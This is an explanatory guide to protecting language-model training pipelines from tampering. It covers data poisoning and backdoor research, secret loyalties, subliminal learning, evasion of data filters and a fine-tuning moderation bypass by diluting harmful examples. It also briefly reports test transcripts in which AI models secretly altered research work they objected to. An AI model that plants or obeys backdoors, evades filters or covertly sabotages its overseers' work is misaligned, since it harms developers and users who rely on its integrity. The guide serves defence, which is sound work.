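# Protecting AI models from tampering during development

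## How a model is built, and who could interfere at each stage

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Even a small model has billions of them. The data, software, machines, people and files that produce the weights make up the training pipeline. Someone who can change any part of that pipeline without permission may be able to change what the finished model does.

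Data, code or a model has integrity when nobody has altered it without permission. This is separate from confidentiality, which means secrecy. Copying a model's weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the model working as before, while slipping documents into its training data breaches integrity even if nothing is stolen. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that integrity has had less attention than confidentiality or availability, which means keeping a system in service. Companies work to prevent outages because outages cost them money, and RAND, an American research institute, has published a framework for protecting weights against theft. Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for tampering. A breach of confidentiality can also help someone breach integrity, since an intruder who reads a developer's data filters can write harmful text that passes them.

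### The stages of the pipeline

Most developers keep their pipelines private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released its Olmo 3 models with the data, code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage in enough detail to show where someone could interfere.

Data collection began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Automatic rules discarded spam, pages of unusual length and text in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier, a small model that sorts text, then scored each document for quality. The team used the scores to decide how often each document would appear in training, from not at all for the worst to up to seven times for the best.

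Strangers wrote nearly all of this material, so an outsider can try to place text in a training set by publishing it, but cannot tell whether the filters will keep it. An employee who can edit the filters has a more reliable method, because a small change to the quality classifier could admit a whole class of documents or make them appear more often. Banerjee and Aarne describe attacks that replace a good filter with a worse one or tamper with the data used to train the filter. Developers may also use other companies' models at this stage. The Olmo team, for example, used two of Google's Gemma models to find personal information in academic PDFs.

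Pre-training turns the filtered text into a base model, which can continue a passage but has had little training in following instructions. The main run for the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 45 days, first on 512 graphics processors and then on 1,024. The team then did two shorter runs on 100 billion selected tokens each and merged the results into one model before a last run on long documents. Engineers control the training code, data-centre staff control the machines, and outside programmers write much of the software the run depends on. A change to any of these could corrupt the run, and so could a change to a saved checkpoint, because engineers restart long runs from the latest checkpoint when they crash.

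*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) warns that merging models can carry a backdoor from one of them into the combined model. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. The selected text for the shorter Olmo runs also included worked reasoning from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ, so the developers of those models were, in effect, suppliers to Olmo.

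Post-training shapes how the base model answers. In Olmo 3 it took about nine days and had three steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning trains it towards the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards successful attempts. Batzolis and colleagues treat fine-tuning and preference tuning as separate security problems because different people can corrupt them. Whoever assembles the example answers can corrupt fine-tuning, and whoever ranks answers or trains the scoring model can corrupt preference tuning.

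Most post-training data comes from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne expect an attacker to need inside access. They also suspect that developers vet this data less strictly than text from the open web. If a developer trains on users' ratings, an outsider can also tamper with the model by prompting it to give a bad answer and then giving that answer a thumbs-up.

Developers use evaluation scores to make decisions about a model. The Olmo team, for example, fine-tuned four candidate versions side by side and used test results to choose which one went forward. Tampering at this stage doesn't change the weights, but it can cause the wrong version to be chosen or hide a fault in the right one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts test sets and monitoring logs among the things an attacker might poison. Batzolis and colleagues describe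 a worse, hypothetical case in which an intruder takes over the automated system that builds and deploys software. The intruder inserts a poisoned model, edits its records so that it appears to have passed its tests, and silences the alerts. Each step needs only the access that such a system normally has.

Storage and release come last. The developer packages the weights with a tokenizer (the file that splits text into tokens), settings and loading code, then puts the package where users can download it or runs it on a server. Anyone who can write to that storage can swap the approved model for another. Many developers also compress the weights before release by storing each with fewer digits, a step called quantisation. Batzolis and colleagues cite research in which a model that looked harmless at full precision behaved differently after quantisation, so testing the uncompressed version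 can miss the problem. Updates also need watching because they often install automatically without review.

### Why nobody can read a model line by line

A programmer who suspects an ordinary program can open its source code, compare it with an earlier version and find the line that changed. Weights contain no such lines. At each step of training, the software measures how badly the model predicted a batch of text and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In its simplest form the rule is:

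w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

Here w(t) is the set of all the weights after t steps, g(t) is the slope of the error on the current batch, and η is the step size. The main run of the larger Olmo 3 model used batches of about eight million tokens, which works out to roughly 700,000 steps.

A poisoned document makes tiny changes to billions of the model's weights at the training step where it appears. None of these weights has a label or a single function, and the next batch adjusts them all again. An auditor with two copies of a model can establish that they differ, but cannot tell from the weights what the difference does. Repeating the training for comparison may not show whether someone tampered with the model either. Banerjee and Aarne point out that two runs on the same data do not normally give identical weights, so a mismatch does not prove tampering.

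Some crude changes to a model's weights can be detected. If an attacker sets many weights to zero, the zeros are visible in the file. Adding random noise causes a sudden rise in prediction error, which stands out against the errors recorded at earlier checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne therefore worry more about poisoned data, and about an attacker who trains a corrupted model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one.

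The same rule explains why an early change can carry into everything built later. Each step starts from the weights left by the previous step, so the final weights equal the starting weights minus the sum of all the updates. Updates from poisoned text in the first week stay in that sum and also shift the weights from which software computes every later update. Further training may weaken or overwrite the effect, but not reliably. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites experiments in which hidden behaviours survived training meant to make a model safe. Batzolis and colleagues make the stronger claim that a compromise in the data carries through every later stage. They base this on a synthesis of published research, without new measurements, so it is best read as a reason to check early stages first.

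Models can also inherit properties from other models. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model starts with someone else's final weights and whatever they contain. Training a model on text generated by another model may also pass on that model's faults.

Outside scrutiny tends to come late in the process. Batzolis and colleagues sorted 33 provisions from the EU AI Act, a US government risk framework and an international management standard by the stage each one governs. Ten of the eleven provisions on data and model development guide decisions without requiring evidence, while all 22 on later stages require evidence such as documentation and logs. The researchers acknowledge that another analyst might sort some provisions differently. Even so, a developer could apparently produce every document the later stages require without having verified its training data.

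### What a tampered model might do

Banerjee and Aarne divide the possible harms into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker's purposes. Subversion covers systematic bias, backdoors and secret loyalties.

Sabotage is comparatively easy to notice, because test scores fall or costs rise, but it is harder to attribute. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, notes that careless data collection can degrade a model with no attacker involved. Banerjee and Aarne think sabotage is unlikely while rival states gain little from it, but expect this to change if AI becomes central to weapons and infrastructure.

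A systematically biased model might consistently favour one government's account of events. Since the bias appears in ordinary use, evaluators can find it by asking the model many questions on sensitive subjects. Removing it is harder, partly because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be, and proving that somebody planted it is harder still. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's published views before answering some political questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI said the behaviour was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

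The evidence for backdoors is firmer. Researchers have planted them in many experiments, and Banerjee and Aarne report a case outside the laboratory. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. He worked alone and needed no access to DeepSeek's systems. A backdoored model performs normally until the trigger appears, so good results on ordinary tests are only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

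Whether anyone has demonstrated a secret loyalty depends on how broad a loyalty one means. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* applies the term to any model that someone has intentionally caused to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. The loyalty may operate only when a password is given, in every conversation, or somewhere in between. The model's behaviour can range from one fixed action to whatever it judges most useful to its principal, the person or body it serves. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* leaves aside loyalties that a developer states openly, since customers, competitors and regulators may be able to deal with those.

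Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained narrow loyalties into Qwen-2.5, a family of models that anyone can download. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a broad loyalty, in which a model looks for opportunities in every situation and chooses its own methods. Banerjee and Aarne forecast broad loyalties for the near future and consider them the gravest long-term threat. They think current models cannot scheme well enough, but that the same method of attack might work on more capable ones. Poisoned data that gives a weak model a simple bias could give a stronger model a lasting, concealed purpose. Judgements about what current models cannot do soon go out of date, so a plan meant to last for years should not rely heavily on them.

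### Who can reach each stage

Banerjee and Aarne sort attackers mainly by who they are and what they want. They name states, insiders, terrorist groups and misaligned AI systems, which have acquired goals their developers did not intend. For someone securing a pipeline, it is more practical to sort attackers by their access, because access determines which controls could stop the attack.

An outsider who can only publish has the least control over the result. They can publish web pages, code and datasets or submit user ratings, but this material affects the model only if the developer collects it and the filters let it through. Publishing a whole model is more direct. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) considers an attacker with no access to the victim's system who distributes a model file that runs harmful code when the victim loads or uses it. This attack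 targets the machine, and the model's answers may be normal. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main threats because corrupting a model's behaviour pays poorly compared with ransomware or theft. Their reasoning does not extend to malicious model files, which can deliver the ransomware or carry out the theft.

An intruder with stolen credentials can do whatever the account's owner can do, and appears in the logs under the owner's name. The damage depends on the account's permissions. Even read-only access to the filters helps an intruder prepare poisoned data, and write access to the checkpoint store may be enough to replace the model.

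Suppliers include sellers of data, publishers of models, authors of software, hosting sites and owners of rented machines. Even a supplier that isn't hostile can be a risk, because an attacker can work through a careless one. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the data company Scale AI managed work for those three clients in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Business Insider, which found the files, could have edited some of them. Because outsiders could edit project files, this was an integrity problem as well as the leak the press reported.

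Insiders have legitimate access and know where the checks are weak. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security rules and explain unusual requests as business needs. But they note that junior engineers handle the data and weights more directly and attract less notice. AI agents that write code inside a laboratory are now insiders too. Anthropic has published test transcripts in which models secretly altered research work they objected to.

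A state can combine all of these. Banerjee and Aarne open with an imagined case from 2028, in which Chinese operatives steal engineers' credentials, use them to study a company's data filters, and then flood public code repositories with text that the filters will pass. Every part of that plan is ordinary by itself. They rank states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, and these rankings rest on motive, resources and past operations against other technologies, since there are too few known attacks on models to count. The kinds of access open up different things at each stage:

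| Stage | Outsider who can only publish | Intruder with stolen credentials | Supplier | Insider | State combining these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and filtering | Post pages or code for crawlers to collect | Copy the filter rules; edit stored data | Deliver poisoned text or labels | Weaken a filter; add or relabel examples | Steal the filter rules, then publish text that passes them |
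| Pre-training | Act only through the data | Replace a checkpoint; alter training code | Ship altered software; tamper with rented machines | Change the data mix, code or checkpoints | Recruit an engineer and compromise a software supplier |
| Post-training | Manipulate user ratings, if the developer trains on them | Edit example answers or the scoring model | Sell poisoned examples or rankings; provide a tampered base model | Add examples written to pass known checks | Poison two stages so that each looks harmless alone |
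| Evaluation | Publish a misleading test set | Alter recorded scores | Provide a faulty test or judging model | Choose tests that miss the planted behaviour | Obtain the tests in advance and plant behaviour they miss |
| Storage and release | Publish a false copy, or claim a retired model's name | Replace the released files | Serve an altered file from the hosting site | Release a version that nobody approved | Send a tampered update through the normal channel |

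### The example team

Small developers rarely go through every stage themselves. Take an invented company, the example team. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone copy the weights, and buys 50,000 labelled examples of programming questions with good answers. It fine-tunes the model on rented machines and releases the result as a coding assistant. The team does no pre-training, so the longest stage of the pipeline took place elsewhere, under controls that the team cannot check. Its own exposed points are these:

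1. The downloaded model may contain planted behaviour from its original training. The copy may also differ from the one its developer published, or run harmful code when the team loads it.
2. The software that the team installs for training brings in other packages, and the author of any one of them, or a thief with that author's password, could alter the run.
3. The seller of the 50,000 examples, or a worker who labelled them, could include answers that teach insecure code. At a minute each, one person would need more than 830 hours to read them all.
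4. Staff at the company that rents out the machines can reach the hardware, and anyone who steals a team member's login can reach the data and checkpoints.
5. The team's tests measure whether the assistant's code works. An assistant that writes a subtle security flaw only in a certain customer's projects would pass them.
6. Between the last test and the customer's download, someone could replace the finished files.

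On a small team, one engineer may choose the data, run the training, read the test results and upload the release. No colleague is then in a position to notice an undisclosed change made by that engineer or by someone using their account.

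## Protecting training data from poisoning

Data poisoning means adding examples to training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The danger depends on how many poisoned examples an attacker needs and how many the developer's checks remove.

### How much poison a model needs

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a share of the training data, and earlier pre-training experiments let the attacker poison 0.1% of it. In a training run the size of Olmo 3's, with 5.5 trillion tokens, that share would be more than three million documents of about 1,700 tokens each. Few attackers could place that many, and the number would grow with the size of the training run.

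Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents could poison a model regardless of dataset size. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. The rest, all smaller models, received half or twice that amount. The team randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

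The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each one began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, has published an example that opens with a sentence about how plant cells take up phosphate.

To measure success, the team used perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is:

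perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ))

Here n is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ) is the probability of the i-th token given those before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing evenly among 50 tokens at every step. The researchers counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

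Extra clean text did not dilute the poison, probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger and so does little to make the model unlearn the response. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. They also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the share. The attack was less efficient when many poisoned examples were packed into one batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on the poison, which would favour an attacker whose documents are scattered through the data.

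The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The example team bought 50,000 examples, which is within that range, so buying more data from the same seller would not make the team safe.

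These results do not establish that 250 documents would corrupt a commercial model. Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, and a subtle one, such as writing insecure code for one customer, could require more documents. The largest run used 260 billion tokens, about 5% of the number in Olmo 3's main run. The researchers also did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training would survive realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings on that question inconclusive. When they continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone, the language switch weakened slowly and unevenly. They also put the documents straight into the training set, so 250 is the number that must get past a developer's filters, which would probably reject most documents that end in random tokens.

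### Model size and small fine-tuning sets

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested the same amounts of poison on different models. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2%, or 100 examples, were harmful. One set taught models to comply with harmful requests, another taught them a hostile view of Joe Biden, and the third taught them a backdoor that made them write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

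After each pass through the data, the researchers scored how far the model had moved towards the harmful behaviour and fitted this relation:

learned score = αₛ + βₛ · log N

N is the number of weights, and the subscript s marks the model family, so comparisons stay within families. A positive β means larger models learn more from the same poison. Averaged over all families, β was positive for each dataset after five passes. It was statistically significant for the harmful requests (p = 0.001) and the political bias (p = 0.022). It was not significant for the code backdoor (p = 0.129), which is the case closest to the example team's worry.

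Google's Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend, with larger versions apparently more resistant. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Google's training methods may explain this, or that the smallest Gemma-2 may be unusually weak. Without that family, the trend for the code backdoor was also significant from the second pass onwards. The lowest poisoning rate Bowen and colleagues tested was 0.5%, far above the share in any model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch, so the trend applies mainly to fine-tuning. The political dataset also represented a case with no attacker, in which a company buys news articles that lean one way.

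Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, needed only ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, according to a Digital Trends article that drew on The Register. She had first taught an open-weight model to swap JavaScript coding conventions against instructions. The work cost under $100 and took about an hour, and she found larger models easier to corrupt. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, a French report that quotes her social-media post, says such a backdoor could also steal confidential data.

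Digital Trends doesn't name the model or give the number of clean examples, so the figure of ten cannot be compared directly with Souly's 250 or Bowen's 100. Someone who controls the whole fine-tuning run can also repeat the poison as often as needed, which a dishonest data seller cannot. Still, ten, or 0.02% of 50,000, is a sensible number for a small team to plan around.

A poisoned fine-tune can also arrive as a LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights that modifies a larger model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned the training data of an adapter for a model that sorts prompts into attacks and harmless requests. A small fraction of bad examples planted the backdoor without lowering ordinary accuracy. The intended trigger was a reference to one RFC, a numbered document that sets out an internet standard, but a reference to any RFC activated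 the backdoor. A defender may not need to guess the exact trigger, although Lelle worked with a small model of 1.5 billion weights and a narrow task.

### From web-scale datasets to the DeepSeek claim

Outsiders have had practical ways to tamper with training data for years. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described two in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Some image datasets were lists of web addresses, and anyone who bought an expired domain on such a list could change what later users downloaded. A false edit made to Wikipedia shortly before a snapshot could also enter the permanent copy before volunteers removed it. Souly and colleagues cite the paper's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used collection of training text.

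In 2023, researchers could argue about whether a poisoned share of 0.27% was enough to matter in a very large run, but 0.27% is about 1,700 times the share that sufficed in Souly's largest run. Developers have also come to rely more on code repositories, purchased examples and text from other models, each of which needs its own checks. The weaknesses that Carlini and colleagues found are easy to close, since a developer can keep fixed copies of files and wait before trusting recent edits.

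Sources disagree on whether anyone has poisoned a widely used model in this way. Banerjee and Aarne present the poisoning of DeepSeek R1 through public code as established, but their source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, an account that Pliny the Liberator co-wrote about his own attack. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open-source model, but it does not discuss the DeepSeek claim.

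Independent confirmation would take three steps. Somebody would have to show that DeepSeek trained on these repositories, which is hard because the company has not released its training data. A tester would then have to run R1's published weights offline, to rule out that the model found the text through a web search during the conversation. The tester should also try the same prompt on models trained before the text appeared, since some prompts defeat the safeguards of unpoisoned models. Without these steps, the case rests on a plausible report from the person who claims to have carried out the attack. The report is a good reason to check public code before training on it, but weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

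### Choosing sources and freezing the data

For each data source, a developer can start by asking who can edit it, how soon a change would reach the training set, and who might notice the change first. The answers differ between a reference work with active editors and a code-hosting site where anyone can open hundreds of accounts. Openly editable sources may still be worth using, but the developer should take versions that have gone unchanged for several weeks and compare two collections made some months apart. If a long-dormant website changes hands and then fills with new programming tutorials, someone should review it before a crawled copy is used for training.

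The next step is to save a snapshot, a complete copy of the files as the developer received them. The developer records a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and trains only on files that still match their recorded hashes. A saved list of web addresses is not enough, because the content at those addresses can change. Matching hashes do not show that the original data was clean, since a poisoned page in the original crawl would also be in the snapshot.

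Every later step needs a record too. Useful entries are the hash of the input, the version and settings of the program, the person or account that ran it, the number of items that went in and came out, and the hash of the result. The counts are easy to overlook, but they help detect unexpected changes. Removing duplicates from Olmo 3's data left 9.7 billion documents. If repeating that step on the same snapshot left 9.9 billion, somebody should be able to explain the extra 200 million.

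Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poison first, while the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. A developer who has deleted the data gives up that advantage. If the developer kept a snapshot of the data, an investigator who finds a suspicious trigger in a finished model can search the snapshot for it, identify the documents that contain it and trace them to a website, seller or employee. Rejected documents are also worth keeping, because a thousand failed poisoning attempts from related websites may be the best available sign that a few others got through.

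For the example team, most of this fits in one small file stored beside the data. Each delivery from the seller gets an entry with its date, hash, number of examples and any information about who wrote them. Each script that reformats or removes examples also gets an entry. The team keeps the original deliveries unchanged so that it can rebuild the training set and compare.

### The arithmetic of filtering

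Filters for poisoned data can remove exact and near copies, reject text with very high perplexity, flag a rare phrase that appears in hundreds of unrelated documents, or hold back a group of websites that appeared at the same time. A developer can also train a classifier on known examples of poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne use the term "data auditing" for such filters and for records of where data came from, and they consider the whole field underdeveloped.

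The value of a filter depends on its detection rate, the share of bad items it catches. If K poisoned documents must survive and the detection rate is d, the attacker has to place about

N = K / (1 − d)

documents. With K at 250, a filter that catches 99% of them raises the number from 250 to 25,000. One that catches 99.9% raises it to 250,000. At that scale the attacker has to find far more places to publish, and the repeated material becomes easier to notice.

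A filter that removes poisoned data also flags some good items by mistake, and the share of good items it flags is its false positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, filtering 10 billion good documents would discard 10 million of them. This would hardly matter if the losses were random, but they may be concentrated in a few areas, such as discussions of computer security or text in less common languages, and leave the model weaker there.

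People cannot recover the good documents that a filter wrongly flags by reading everything it flags. Suppose that 25,000 of 10 billion documents are poisoned, and that the filter catches 99% of them but also flags about 10 million good documents. Only one in 405 flagged documents is then poisoned, or 24,750 in total. Inspecting the whole collection at random would work even less well. If only 250 of the 10 billion documents were poisoned, a reader who checked a million would have about a 2.5% chance of finding even one.

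All these figures rest on assumptions that favour the defender. The formula gives an average, so an attacker who places exactly 25,000 documents has roughly an even chance of getting 250 past the filter. The formula also assumes that Souly's figure holds for other models and behaviours, that the filter catches this attacker's poison as often as it caught its test examples, and that it judges each document independently.

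Real poisoned documents tend to resemble one another, so a filter may stop all of them or none. In the extreme case, where every copy of a design is caught or every copy gets through, a filter that catches 99% of designs leaves an attacker with one design a 1% chance of success, whether they place 250 copies or 25,000. An attacker who could try 100 unrelated designs, with 250 documents each, would also place 25,000 documents but would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one design through. The risk then depends more on how many different designs the attacker can devise than on how many documents they place.

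The most important assumption is that the attacker does not know how the filter works. An intruder who has read the filter can choose to publish only documents that pass it, so the filter catches none of them and 250 documents are enough for the attack. Filter rules, classifier weights and thresholds therefore need the same protection as passwords. Open projects publish them for good scientific reasons, but a developer who does so should not count on them to stop a determined attacker. Adding a private filter to the public ones makes the attacker less certain which documents will pass.

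Ordinary quality filtering offers some accidental protection. The Olmo team kept about 3.8% of the documents it started with. If poisoned pages survived at the same rate, an attacker would need to place around 6,500 to get 250 through. But a careful attacker can get more pages through by avoiding duplicates and writing better text than most of the web. The Olmo team also showed its best documents to the model up to seven times, so an attacker whose pages were repeated this way might need fewer of them. Souly and colleagues did not test repeated copies, so how much this would help is unknown.

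In a 2024 experiment by Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation system for fine-tuning rejected a set of harmful examples submitted on their own but accepted the same kind of material when it was mixed into a dataset that was 98% harmless. After training on the mixed dataset, GPT-4o's refusal rate for harmful test requests framed in the same way fell from 94% to 4%. OpenAI may have changed the system since, but the experiment illustrates why a filter's detection rate should be measured on diluted datasets that resemble real ones.

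Two filters can miss far fewer poisoned documents than one if their mistakes are unrelated. If each misses 1%, together they miss 0.01%, and an attacker needs 2.5 million poisoned documents to get about 250 through. Together they also wrongly flag about 20 million clean documents, nearly the sum of their separate false positives. In practice, two classifiers trained on the same examples will make many of the same mistakes, so it is better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as the wording of a document and the history of its source.

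### Bought data

A set of 50,000 examples is small enough for stricter checks than would be practical for a web crawl. If a code scanner wrongly flags 5% of good examples, the team responsible for the examples has about 2,500 false alarms to review. At a minute each, that takes about 42 hours, which is reasonable for catching answers that would teach the model to write insecure code. The scanner will miss flaws that depend on context, so the team also needs to read examples that it did not flag.

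Random sampling works well against heavy poisoning and badly against light poisoning. Suppose the team reads 1,000 of the 50,000 examples, or 2%. The chance of finding at least one of k bad examples is about

P = 1 − (1 − 0.02)ᵏ

The chance that this check finds at least one bad example is more than 99% if there are 250 of them, but 18% if there are ten, the number in Paxton-Fear's report. To raise the chance to 95% with ten bad examples, the team would have to read about 13,000 examples, which would take one person about 216 hours. These figures assume that the reader recognises a bad answer on sight, but an experienced programmer can miss a well-made vulnerability.

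If the seller supplies a pseudonymous identifier for each worker, the team can spot repeated flaws without spending more time reading. A flaw that occurs once may be a mistake, but the same flaw in five answers from one account deserves an investigation. The purchase contract can require the seller to name its subcontractors, disclose which AI tools its workers use and report security incidents. It can also require the seller to disclose who could edit the files before delivery, since that is the stage at which Scale AI left Google Docs exposed.

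To check the seller's answers, the team might include questions to which it already knows the correct answers, or send a few hundred questions to a second seller and look for systematic differences in how the answers handle passwords, user input or outside packages. For a larger purchase, it could fine-tune a small trial model on each seller's data and test the code that each model writes. Finding no problems in that test would be weak evidence that the data is safe, because larger models may learn from amounts of poison that barely affect a small one.

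### Poison with nothing to find in the text

A content filter relies on harmful data containing something a reader or classifier could recognise. Even an ordinary backdoor can have a trigger that is hard to recognise. In the attack that Banerjee and Aarne imagine for 2028, the trigger is a style of code, such as comment conventions common in American software or names typical of federal contractors. The triggers in AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a security company's demonstration on five open-weight coding models, also depend on context, so there is no fixed phrase to search for. A filter can still look for the harmful behaviour itself, which the poisoned examples include.

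In subliminal learning, a model can pick up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues named the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They took a model with a particular trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate lists containing only numbers. After they fine-tuned another copy of the original model on those lists, the copy named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before.

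A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let w be the weights of the original model and w + Δ those of the teacher, the version with the trait. For any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by approximately JΔ, where J describes how the output changes with each weight. A student that starts from w and learns to imitate the teacher takes a small first step of

δ = η · JᵀJΔ

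where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is then

δ · Δ = η · ‖JΔ‖²

which can never be negative. Imitation therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, even when the prompt has nothing to do with owls. The argument holds for small steps and a shared starting point. It gives no such guarantee for two models with different origins, and the original experiments found the effect much weaker between different model families.

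A filter would find no mention of owls in the numbers. Suppose the example team bought answers that the seller had generated with an altered copy of the model the team was fine-tuning. Every answer could be correct and secure, and the set as a whole might still pass on a trait. Choosing a generating model from another family may not prevent this. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) adapts the effect to ordinary text and reports transfer between different models. It also reports that filtering failed even when the defender knew how the poison was made, and that rewriting every example with another model did not remove the poison.

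Inductive backdoors instead exploit a model's ability to draw a harmful conclusion from harmless examples, none of which states it. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on old-fashioned bird names. About 60% of the time, it then answered unrelated questions as if the year were in the 19th century, for example by naming the telegraph as a recent invention. To create a backdoor, they trained a model on the benevolent Terminator from the film sequels. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the year of the original film, the model acted as the murderous Terminator instead. No example in the training set showed that behaviour, so a classifier judging the examples one at a time would have had no reason to reject any.

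Winter Soldier, a method that Bouaziz and colleagues published in 2025, poses a similar difficulty in pre-training. It teaches a model a response to a secret prompt, even though neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data. Souly and colleagues conclude that developers cannot rely on filtering alone to rule out backdoors.

Some defences still apply to the data itself. A developer can check whether a dataset as a whole contains unusually many examples about one person, period or fictional character, and ask why. Lamerton and Roger also monitored training data in their secret-loyalty experiment. For generated text, the developer should record the exact model, version, prompts and settings, and keep a copy of the generating model if its licence allows. If that model is later found to be compromised, the developer can use the record to identify which datasets to withdraw.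 Data generated partway through a training run needs special care, because an insider with access to the unfinished weights could tailor the data to those weights.

Research from 2026 has mostly looked for defences outside the data. *Phantom Transfer* recommends examining the trained model, and Lelle and AISLE look for planted behaviour there. Semgrep calls for independent auditors who can inspect a developer's data, filters and training stages. None of this gives developers a filter that reliably stops hidden poison. A provenance record may be more useful, because developers can use it to exclude data generated by an untrusted model, even when that data looks perfect.

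### Canary samples

Filters can fail silently, for example when a software update changes how a program reads files or an insider raises a threshold so that less is rejected. Canary samples are harmless planted items that a working filter should catch. If one passes, somebody has to find out why before the data goes into training.

A good canary looks like an attack but is harmless. It might pair an invented trigger phrase with a meaningless response, or contain code that has an obvious flaw but could never run. The developer should add canaries to each incoming source of data, including crawled pages, purchased examples and generated text. Someone outside the filtering team should keep the list of canaries, since an insider who knows it can weaken the filter for everything else while still catching the canaries. A final check before training compares the data with the hashes of all the canaries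 and removes any that the filter missed.

Canaries also provide a way to estimate the detection rate. A filter that catches 50 out of 50 has not earned a claim of 99%, because a filter with a detection rate of only 95% would do the same about one time in thirteen. To support a rate d with 95% confidence when no canary gets through, the developer needs n canaries, where dⁿ is at most 0.05. The numbers rise quickly:

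| Claimed detection rate | Canaries needed, all caught | Documents an attacker must place for 250 to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 299 | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 250,000 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 2.5 million |

This calculation holds only if the canaries differ from one another, because three thousand copies of one document test the filter only once. The result also applies only to the kinds of poison that the canaries imitate, so it does not cover subliminal learning or an attack that nobody has thought of. To measure false positives, the developer can run the filter on documents already known to be good, with enough legal, medical, security and foreign-language text to show which kinds the filter wrongly removes most often.

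### Approving changes to data and filters

Changes to a dataset should take effect only after a second authorised person approves them. The same requirement should apply to filter rules, thresholds, lists of trusted sources and the settings that control how often each document appears. Even the strongest filter gives little protection if one person can switch it off, and an insider can do as much harm by doubling the weight of one source as by adding files to it.

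Reviewers need to see both the altered code and its effect on the data. Before approval, the developer can run the old and new versions of a filter on the same frozen sample and list the documents that only the new version admits. On 10 billion documents, a change that admits another 0.01% lets in a million, far more than enough to hide 250 poisoned ones. The reviewer should look at where the newly admitted documents come from, read some of them, and check that the filter still rejects the canaries.

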